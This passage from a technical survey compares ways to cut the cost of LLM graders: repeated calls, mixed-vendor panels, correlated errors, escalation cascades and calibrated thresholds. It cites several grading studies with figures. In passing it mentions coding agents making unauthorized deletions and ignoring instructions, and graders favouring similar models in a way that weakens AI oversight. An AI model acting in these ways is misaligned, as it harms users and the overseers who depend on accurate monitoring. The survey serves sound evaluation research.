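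Averaging scores from different vendors' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because the models' biases partly cancel. Apollo recommends Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano as a cheap pair, at $0.044 per transcript, though it advises against using Nano alone. The best group of three (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had a rank correlation of 0.92 and cost $0.89 per transcript. That correlation is 0.02 higher than Opus alone, for more than twice the price. Apollo chose the best groups on the same transcripts it used to score them, so that gain is an upper limit.

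The reference scores also came from models. Several models scored and reviewed each transcript in multiple stages, and they had information about the failure in it. Apollo's staff adjusted this process until they agreed with 99 out of 100 scores that they reviewed by hand. That agreement is some evidence against large errors, but people who see a plausible score first may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one themselves.

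A grader can therefore do well in this study by sharing the biases of the models that made the reference scores. The advantage of averaging several vendors' models may also be partly an artifact, because several models produced the reference together and it is likely to resemble such an average. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any single grader agreed with the reference. Comparing the graders with independent expert scores on a few hundred transcripts would show how much of the ranking holds.

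A single grader's rank correlation also varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure. For most models, unauthorized deletions were the easiest to grade and ignored instructions the hardest. Only 45 transcripts had a reference score of 10, too few to show much about how graders handle the most serious failures.

Apollo's finding that small models are worse at this task seems to conflict with RAND's results for Llama 4 Maverick. Apollo's evidence is better for long transcripts because it includes about 90 times as many, and they come from real coding sessions. But Apollo didn't test Llama, and vendors have replaced some of the small models it advises against, such as Haiku 4.5. Their successors need to be tested for accuracy on such transcripts.

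## Repeating and combining cheap graders

The money saved by using a cheap grader can pay for several verdicts on each answer, either from the same model or from a panel of different ones. Repeating one grader reduces its random error but not its bias. A panel can also reduce bias if its members make different mistakes, but in recent tests the members made many of the same mistakes.

### Random error and bias

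Suppose experts give an essay 4 points out of 10, and a grader scores it four times, giving 5, 6, 6 and 7. The spread around the grader's average of 6 is random error, and the 2-point gap between that average and the experts' score is bias. Averaging in a hundred more calls would reduce the random error, but the essay would still score about 2 points too high.

When verdicts are pass or fail, taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make a mistake more likely. Suppose a grader passes one wrong answer 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. A majority vote over three calls passes them 22% and 78% of the time, and a vote over nine calls passes them 10% and 90% of the time. The verdicts become more consistent, but the grader still passes one of the two wrong answers on average.

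Random errors also average out across a benchmark's items. If each score varies by about 1 point from call to call, the average over 1,000 items varies by about 0.03 points. Repeated grading is therefore most useful for small benchmarks, or when the scores of individual items matter.

If a grader is equally lenient with every model, one can measure that leniency once and subtract it, without repeated calls. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, gives such an offset for each of five graders. With the offset, any one of the five ranks a model within three places of where the full panel ranks it. An offset can't correct mistakes that differ from answer to answer, or favoritism toward particular models.

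### Why correlated errors limit a panel

Suppose k graders score each answer, each grader's error has variance s², and any two graders' errors have correlation r. The sum of the k errors has a variance of k × s² from the individual errors plus k(k − 1) × r × s² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

More graders shrink only the second term. The table shows what remains of a single grader's error variance.

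| Graders | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 87% |
| 8 | 30% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 80% |

The typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so using eight graders instead of one reduces it by 45% when the correlation r is 0.2, but by only 9% when r is 0.8. Eight graders cost 2.7 times as much as three, but when r is 0.8 their variance is less than 5% lower.

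The same formula covers repeated calls to one grader, where r is the share of the error variance that stays the same from call to call. Leniency that is equal for all answers adds further error, which the variance doesn't include.

By the same formula, a panel of k graders is as precise as k/(1 + (k − 1) × r) independent graders. Eight graders are as precise as 3.3 independent ones when r is 0.2, and 1.2 when r is 0.8.

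### Eight calls and a one-sentence criterion

Lail and Markham (2026), who work for the AI evaluation company Composo AI, tested repeated grading across three price tiers in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 items from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that score answers. Each item has one right answer and three worse ones. The grader scores each answer separately from 1 to 10 and is correct on an item only if the right answer gets the highest score.

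Lail and Markham requested up to eight scores per answer and averaged them. They also tried adding one sentence of criteria for the item's category to the prompt, which they wrote before collecting any data. For mathematics, they told the grader to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The costs in the table are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

| Grader | One call | Three calls | Eight calls | Eight calls with criteria | Cost of eight calls |
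|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (flagship) | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | – | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | – | 82.7% | 83.4% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% | 1.3 |

With eight calls and the criteria, GPT-5.4 mini matched the flagship's eight-call accuracy of 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same price tier as mini, had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. Weaker models gained more from repetition, but nano with eight calls only matched a single call to the flagship. For all three GPT models, the first three calls produced about 70% of the gain.

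The criteria cost almost nothing and raised the flagship's accuracy by 3 points with one call and by 2.1 points with eight. Most of the single-call gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3.

The costs assume that the vendor charges once for reading each answer and eight times for writing a score. Without caching, eight separate calls would cost eight times as much as one, instead of five times. But small models are now cheaper relative to large ones. GPT-5.4 mini cost 30% as much per token as GPT-5.4, while GPT-6 Luna costs 5% as much as GPT-6 Sol. Repeating a small model is therefore better value than before, if the new small models gain as much from repetition as the old ones did.

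Lail and Markham turned reasoning off for every grader. They point out that reasoning, like repeated grading, makes scores less variable, so it might replace some of the repeats. The labels are also imperfect. For the 475 factuality items, Malik and colleagues used two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to label answers as accurate or not, so a grader's accuracy on those items partly measures its agreement with those two models.

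### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Lail and Markham count every tie for the highest score as an error. Ties are common with whole-number scores, and Malik and colleagues also found that language models often give several answers the same rating. Averaging eight scores breaks most of them. For GPT-5.4, the results divide as follows:

| Result | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
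| Right answer scored highest | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer scored highest | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Using eight calls instead of one reduced GPT-5.4's ties by 15.9 percentage points. Correct verdicts rose by 9.8 points and wrong ones by 6.1, which nearly doubled the share of items on which it preferred a wrong answer. When it chose a winner, it was right 90% of the time with one call and 85% with eight, presumably because the items that had been tied were the hard ones.

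Malik and colleagues score a two-way tie as 0.5, a three-way tie as 0.33 and a four-way tie as 0.25. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong answer, GPT-5.4 would have scored 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. If every tie had been four-way, the gain would have been 6 points. The gain would be larger if the right answer was often not among those tied.

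Much of the published gain may therefore come from finer scores rather than better judgment. A benchmark that grades each answer separately as pass or fail has no such ties to break, so eight calls could help it much less. Where ties matter, probability-weighted scores (see the section on safety benchmarks) give a finer scale from a single call, if the model's probabilities are available.

Some of the gain is real noise reduction. Making eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The outputs evidently still varied, so users can't assume that a second call at temperature 0 would give the same verdict.

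### Using the spread of scores to choose a grader

Lail and Markham also tried to save money by using GPT-5.4 only where mini's eight scores for an answer disagreed. None of their three methods paid off:

- Replacing mini's average with GPT-5.4's when the spread exceeded a threshold gave little benefit between the two extremes of using only mini and using only GPT-5.4. Changing the score of one answer rarely changed which of the four won.
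- Blending the two averages, with more weight on GPT-5.4 when mini's scores were spread out, reached 80.2% on held-out items at 6.1 times the baseline cost. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 alone reached 81.5% at 5 times.
- Varying the number of GPT-5.4 calls with the spread, up to an average of two, reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Mini alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

The held-out sets had only about 340 items, so the results for the last two methods are uncertain by more than 4 points either way. The spread was also a poor warning of mistakes, since a grader with a steady bias can give the same wrong score eight times. In a random pair of one item that mini got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one has the larger spread only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

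### Giving more calls to unstable items

The spread of scores is a better guide to where random error is large. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use it to divide a fixed number of calls among items. Each new call goes to the item with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the grader's scores for that item and n is the number of calls it has had. With a budget of B calls, item i ends up with about

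nᵢ = B × σᵢ² / (sum of σ² over all items)

For example, suppose the scores for two items have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and there are 20 calls to divide between them. The rule gives 2 calls to the first item and 18 to the second, so both averages have a standard error of 0.71. With an equal split, the standard errors would be 0.32 and 0.95. The rule is designed to reduce the largest error on any item.

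In practice, the method has to estimate the variances. It first gives every item the same number of calls, then uses a deliberately high estimate of each variance, which falls toward the measured value as calls accumulate. This keeps it from giving too few calls to an item whose first scores happened to be similar.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 chatbot responses with two cheap graders, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, each rating four qualities such as helpfulness. With 50,000 calls, the largest error in GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings was 0.41 points when the calls were divided equally and 0.27 with the adaptive method. Doubling the calls to 100,000 reduced the error from equal division to 0.29. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method saves about half the calls, but in their results it matched or beat equal division with twice the budget in four of the eight combinations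 of grader and quality, and came close in some of the others.

Most benchmarks can't use the method as tested, because it needed about 20 calls per item just to estimate the variances. With a setting that cut this to about 11, its advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. Saha and colleagues measured error against the average of 30 ratings from the same grader, so the gains are only reductions in random error.

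The rule also doesn't make a benchmark's average score any more precise than an equal split does. In the example, the variances of the two averages add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under the rule and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 under an equal split. The two totals are equal for any set of items. The overall average is most precise when calls are proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance, which here means 5 and 15 calls and a total of 0.8.

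### Panels of different models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of replacing one large grader with a mixed panel of small ones. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The graders checked short answers against reference answers, and the table shows their agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

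| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but so did Haiku alone. The panel never led its best member by more than 0.014, and on HotpotQA Haiku was ahead. GPT-4's weakness was also partly due to its prompt, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

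A better reason to use a panel is that the gap between its scores and human scores varied less across the evaluated models in tests by Verga and colleagues. On questions that require several searches, that gap had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 was the grader. Apollo Research likewise found that averaging scores from different vendors' graders worked better than repeating one grader.

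More recent studies measure how much independent information a panel contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar graders could never raise that above 2.6. Five graders provided 90% of what nine did.

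The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single grader was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best grader using the same items it was scored on, which favors it somewhat. Someone choosing a grader in advance would need trusted labels to find the best one. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if its graders' errors had been independent. Giving more accurate graders more weight, or combining votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that estimate.

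All nine graders gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 9% of them. If the graders' errors were independent, a unanimous label would almost never be wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of small and flagship models on choosing the better of two responses. The small panel has five open-weight models with at most about 9 billion parameters each.

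| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench 2 (400 pairs)** | | | |
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Five small and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |
| **PKU-SafeRLHF, on safety (300 pairs)** | | | |
| Five small models | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
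| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Five small and six frontier models | 67% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

The flagships came from three vendors but shared most of their errors, so using different vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors. The small models' errors were much less correlated, but on RewardBench 2 their vote was more than 20 points less accurate than an average flagship. On safety, the three panels were within about 3 points (ten pairs) of each other, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheap panel may be good enough for that task, though none of the panels was very accurate.

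Correlated errors also make panel results look more certain than they are. A benchmark with 100 items has a sample size of 100, even if ten models grade each item. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category and tested whether ten graders significantly preferred the better responses. They found a significant preference in 79% of the draws when they counted each vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

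### Panels made only of small models

Three small graders are hardly better than one at checking answers against a reference. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on 64,824 answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single grader, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They also tested all ten possible three-model panels from the top five graders. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, giving about 40 more correct verdicts than Phi-4 alone but using three times as many calls. The worst panel scored 88.82%.

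Letting the graders debate lowered accuracy. In each debate, three graders gave verdicts, then criticized and revised them for up to five rounds. The most accurate debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member did alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can lead a grader to abandon a correct one.

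Harder tasks produce more disagreement among small models. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small open-weight graders with five large ones on rubric criteria for agents' answers, mostly in science and mathematics. The small panel cost $0.0019 per criterion and the large one $0.064. The two panels gave the same majority verdict on 84% of the criteria. The small panel split three to two on 31% of them and the large one on 9%, so one changed vote in the majority would have reversed nearly a third of the small panel's verdicts.

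Replacing the large panel with the small one changed some models' benchmark scores more than others'. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 49.6% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 34.1% to 31.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 each gained about 0.4 points. The order of the four stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over Opus shrank from 15.5 points to 5.9. Looram and colleagues had no human labels, so the small panel's verdicts could be more accurate where the two panels disagree.

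A panel's score depends less on any one model. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study that applies wargame judging methods to AI grading, replacing a lone grader with another model changed the outcome for 7.9% of submissions. Removing one grader from a panel of four changed it in 3.8% of cases. The comparison is biased toward the panel because removing one of four graders is a smaller change than replacing the only one.

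### When one better grader is the better choice

If the cheap graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of them removes only half of the error variance. A single grader with less than half of a cheap grader's error variance is therefore more accurate than any such panel.

Adding weaker graders can also make a majority vote less accurate than the strongest grader alone. Suppose one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The majority vote is right exactly 90% of the time, so the two extra graders add cost without improving accuracy. If they are right only 70% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 87%. Correlated errors make it even harder for weaker graders to help. In Grayzel's proof-grading test, adding two weaker models to GPT-OSS-120B raised the cost about fivefold without clearly improving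 accuracy.

Long inputs make panels expensive because every member must read the whole text. At the prices in the section on costs, grading 1,000 agent transcripts of 80,000 tokens costs $340 with Claude Opus 5.5, and a panel of just Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol costs the same. Eight calls to Sonnet would cost $1,360. Caching would reduce that to about $390, but the different models in a panel can't share a cache. The smallest models are an exception, since eight calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost only $68 even without caching.

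When inputs are long, it makes sense to try increasing the grader's reasoning effort before adding calls, because the grader then processes the input only once. For GPT-5.6 Luna on OSWorld-Pro, raising reasoning effort from none to maximum added less cost than a second call without reasoning would have, unless the second call could reuse input cached by the first.

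## Sending only doubtful cases to an expensive grader

A strong grader is often more accurate than a panel of weak ones, but paying for it may be wasteful on items that a cheap grader already gets right. Escalation, also called a cascade, uses the expensive grader only where the cheap one seems unsure. In recent tests, escalation often saved more than half the cost but was rarely much more accurate than the best single grader.

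### Cost and accuracy of escalation

The cheap grader first gives a verdict and a confidence signal for every item. The signal can be the probability the grader assigns to its verdict or how consistent its verdicts are over repeated calls. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the cheap grader's verdict stands. Otherwise, the expensive grader judges the item and its verdict replaces the first one.

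If f is the share of items escalated, the average cost per item is

c_cheap + f × c_expensive

In Grayzel's test on proofs, GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.0016 per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 about $0.162. Grading every proof with GPT-OSS-120B and regrading a fifth of them with Opus would cost 0.0016 + 0.2 × 0.162 = $0.034 per proof, 79% less than using Opus for all of them. GPT-OSS-120B accounts for only 5% of that $0.034, so sending fewer proofs to Opus would save far more than finding a cheaper first grader. The true cost could be higher, because doubtful proofs may be longer or need more reasoning than average.

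The table shows invented accuracy figures for 1,000 items with f = 0.2.

| Correct verdicts | 800 kept items | 200 escalated items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader alone | 736 | 110 | 846 |
| Expensive grader alone | 744 | 150 | 894 |
| Escalation | 736 | 150 | 886 |

Escalation is 4 points more accurate than the cheap grader but 0.8 points less accurate than the expensive one. It gives the same verdicts as the expensive grader on the escalated items, so these cancel in the comparison:

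accuracy of escalation − accuracy of expensive grader = (1 − f) × (cheap accuracy on kept items − expensive accuracy on kept items)

Escalation is therefore more accurate than using the expensive grader for every item only if the cheap grader is the more accurate of the two on the items it keeps. This holds even if the expensive grader is perfect on the escalated items. The cheap grader has to be confident and correct on items that the expensive one would get wrong.

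### Decision models as the first grader

Rao and Callison-Burch tested escalation with two decision models, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev. A decision model judges all of an answer's criteria in one request. It is cheap because it returns only probabilities, which also indicate how confident it is. One might also expect it to make different mistakes from an LLM grader that reasons in text.

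The paper's 5,003 answer-criterion pairs are divided into nine panels, drawn from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Two panels have yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and the other for medical chatbot replies. The other seven mostly use rating scales, for texts such as learners' essays and dialogues. The LLM graders were three low-priced models, called "flash-tier" in the paper: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

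Judging everything cost about six cents with either decision model. The LLM graders cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, depending on the grader and on whether it judged one criterion or a whole rubric at a time.

Three LLM graders and nine panels make 27 comparisons for each decision model. When the LLM graders judged one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly less accurate in four comparisons and significantly more accurate in four. The Decider was significantly less accurate in five and more accurate in eight. When the LLM graders judged whole rubrics, Jev was less accurate in three comparisons and the Decider in six.

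In 11 of Jev's 27 comparisons in the one-criterion test, there was too little data to show either a difference or near-equality. The results also vary greatly by task. On learners' essays, Jev matched the human score 13% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini and 47% for the Decider. The two human raters agreed with each other 51% of the time.

### The same confident mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether an LLM grader would correct a decision model's mistakes, using Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven rating-scale panels. The three LLM graders gave 252 verdicts on these 84 pairs, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

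Most of the graders score more harshly than people do, so some errors would repeat even if they were independent. To estimate how many, the researchers measured how often each LLM grader gave the same wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and human score. They calculated that 50.3% of errors would repeat if errors were independent. The LLM graders repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected under independence.

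Disputed labels may explain part of this. On the panels with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the graders may have agreed on a defensible answer. But on the medical panel, physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors examined, and the LLM graders still repeated 32 of 36 verdicts, when 10 would be expected if their errors were independent. The researchers also suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, a clearer rubric might help more than a second grader, but the researchers didn't test this.

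The overlap in errors was largest in Jev's highest confidence band, where the LLM graders repeated 81% to 93% of its errors on the rating-scale panels. Overlap does the most harm to escalation in this band because escalation keeps those verdicts.

### What escalation gained

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate what escalation would have done. The table shows the results with Jev as the first grader. The gain is relative to the best single grader and assumes an ideal threshold, which was chosen and scored on the same pairs. For the last two columns, the researchers chose a threshold on half the data to match the best LLM grader, then tested it on the other half.

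| Panel | Gain with ideal threshold, in points | Cost relative to best LLM grader | Accuracy relative to best LLM grader, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | −0.4 | 6.6% | +1.2 |
| Medical replies | +2.0 | 15.6% | −0.5 |
| Learners' essays | 0.0 | 99.8% | −0.1 |
| Dialogue turns | −5.2 | 45.5% | −0.7 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.0 | 77.9% | −2.1 |
| Assistant replies | +0.6 | 35.6% | −1.8 |
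| Long answers | +0.6 | 39.0% | −0.7 |
| Topical-Chat replies | +0.3 | 47.5% | −1.1 |
| PersonaChat replies | +1.3 | 31.3% | −0.2 |

On seven of the nine panels, escalation cost less than half as much as the best LLM grader and was at most 1.8 points less accurate. The large loss on dialogue turns occurred because the best single grader there was Jev itself, when it was asked for a score instead of a choice between labels. Any gains in accuracy were small. Across all the conditions with flash-tier fallbacks, including high reasoning effort, the largest gain over the best single grader was 2.7 points, which required an ideal threshold.

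On the assistant replies, escalation with the ideal threshold raised accuracy from Jev's 48.6% to 54.8%, but Gemini alone reached 54.3%. Jev's verdict was kept on 193 of the 352 pairs, and the other 159 went to Gemini. Among the escalated pairs, Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 36, and the reverse was true on 14. Among the pairs that were kept, Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 14, and the reverse was true on 12, so escalation produced only two more correct verdicts than Gemini alone.

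Shared mistakes also explain the savings. If the expensive grader would mostly have repeated the cheap grader's errors, keeping the cheap verdict loses little.

When the Decider graded first, the largest gain was 1.7 points. On six of the nine panels, the Decider was already the best single grader in one of its question formats, so an LLM grader had little to improve. On learners' essays, Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the pairs that the Decider got wrong. Escalating those essays would have cost money and lowered accuracy.

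The researchers also escalated doubtful cases to each vendor's next tier up, which gained at most 1.7 points over the best single grader from either tier. However, the higher-tier models were not reliably more accurate than the cheaper ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers did not test a flagship as the fallback, and a much stronger grader might correct more of the cheap grader's errors. Escalation would then save money and improve more on the cheap grader, but it would beat the flagship alone only if the cheap grader were more accurate than the flagship on the items that were not escalated.

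Jev's confidence was a modest guide to its accuracy. On six of the rating-scale panels, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct verdict than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 57% to 70% of the time. The figure was 49% on essays, no better than chance, and 41% for the factuality of long answers. A confidence threshold for factuality would tend to keep the wrong verdicts, so confidence needs to be checked for each criterion. Lail and Markham's attempts to escalate from GPT-5.4 mini failed partly because their signal, the spread of repeated scores, was about as weak.

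### Correlated errors across models

Research on question answering suggests that these shared mistakes also occur outside decision models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a second test, mostly with ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

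Part of this excess probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, escalation doesn't correct an error when the second model gives the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the group of 71, being from the same company was associated with 2.2 points more agreement on errors, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy with about 5.5 points more. In the larger group, the company mattered more than accuracy. Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

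*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures agreement between models with CAPA, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is about 0.39. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option instead of only its top choice.

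Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so test difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. A more accurate fallback is still right more often, but when the first grader is also accurate, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that both make.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without reference answers. Graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Escalating to a similar model may therefore leave this bias in the score.

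Both studies measure shared errors on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now old. Good reference answers could also change which mistakes graders share. But the repeated errors on rubrics and the correlated votes of the flagship panel that Hossain and colleagues tested show the same problem in grading.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A confidence of 90% doesn't mean that a grader is right 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold from human labels instead, so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The user picks a permitted disagreement rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the method ensures that

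Pr(grader agrees with people | grader accepts the item) ≥ 1 − α

The search starts with a high threshold that accepts only the most confident verdicts. It counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels in the calibration set and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. If the limit is no higher than α, the search tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops when the limit exceeds α and uses the last threshold that passed.

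For example, let α and δ both be 0.10. A threshold that accepts 200 calibration items passes with up to 14 disagreements, or 7%. The three-point margin allows for luck, since a grader with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have 14 or fewer disagreements only about 9% of the time. A threshold that accepts only 50 items passes with at most one disagreement.

With several graders, the method sets each grader's threshold using only the calibration items that earlier graders passed on to it. It also divides δ equally among the graders, so three graders with a total δ of 0.10 get 0.033 each. If even the last grader is unsure about an item, the item receives no verdict.

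The method also needs a good measure of the grader's confidence. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo's own probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the grader up to five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. When possible, each prompt uses examples from a different person, to imitate a group of annotators. This reduced the average error to about 10 points.

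They tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on three sets of pairwise comparisons, with δ = 0.10 and about 400 to 500 calibration labels. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Comparisons | Target agreement | Items given a verdict | GPT-4's share of verdicts | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
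| Chatbot replies (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot replies (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

The target held in just over 90% of runs, consistent with the guarantee at δ = 0.10. When GPT-4 was used alone, with the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set and no safety margin, the target held in only 48% to 57% of runs.

The savings depend on how many times the method prompts each grader. On ChatArena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, one prompt per grader cost 66% as much as judging every item with a single GPT-4 call. Five prompts per grader cost 2.8 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline and raised the share of items with a verdict only from 60.9% to 63.2%. Lowering the target to 80%, with one prompt per grader, cut the cost to 22% of the baseline, and the cascade gave verdicts on 78% of the items. GPT-4 alone judged every item and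 agreed with people on 78% of them.

The guarantee covers only items that receive a verdict. People tend to disagree on the rest, so leaving them out would limit the benchmark to clearer cases. Having people judge the remaining items can cost more than all the automated grading. Islam and Song paid $4.70 per pair, and at that rate labeling 22% of 1,000 comparisons would cost about $1,030.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration items and the new items are independent draws from the same population. Adding a model whose answers differ from those in the calibration set breaks this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested this on ChatArena by calibrating on some models and testing on others. The results still met the target in more than 90% of runs, but with a target of 85%, the share of items with a verdict fell to 55%. This is reassuring for similar chatbots, but it doesn't show that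 the threshold would hold for a much stronger model or a different task.

Even when the assumption is true, the guarantee applies only to the average over all accepted items. A grader could agree with people on 95% of one model's answers and 75% of another's and still meet an 85% target. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower a score, so it can't replace checking each evaluated model's error rates.

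The high agreement comes largely from withholding verdicts, so it doesn't conflict with the small gains from escalation on rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend using the labels that set the threshold to check how often the two graders make the same mistakes. This requires running the expensive grader on the whole calibration set, which would cost $81 for 500 items at the Opus price above.

### Choosing the grader before grading

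Escalation includes the cost of the cheap grader on every item, even when its verdict is discarded. A router avoids this by choosing one grader for each item before grading, which costs (1 − f) × c_cheap + f × c_expensive per item, where f is the share of items sent to the expensive grader. The saving is negligible if the expensive grader costs 100 times as much as the cheap one, but it can matter when the prices are close. If the cheap grader costs 1 unit per item, the expensive one costs 4, and half the items go to the expensive one, escalation costs 3 units per item and routing costs 2.5.

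Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and code, and trained a router called RACER to switch a grader's reasoning on or off for each item. RACER takes as input a numerical representation of the question and the two answers being compared. Let z be an item, l its correct label, and a the chosen mode, with 1 for reasoning and 0 for no reasoning. The reward r is 1 if the verdict matches l and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost. A simple router would use the policy π that has the highest average reward on the training data while keeping the average cost within a budget C.

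Such a router can fail when the new items differ from the training data. Reasoning may help less than expected, or it may take more tokens and exceed the budget. RACER therefore solves

maximize over π: min over ρ′ in U of E[r(z, a, l)]

subject to: max over ρ′ in U of E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here U is the set of all data distributions ρ′ within a fixed distance of the training data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. RACER looks for the policy with the best accuracy on the least favorable distribution in U, while staying within budget on the most expensive one.

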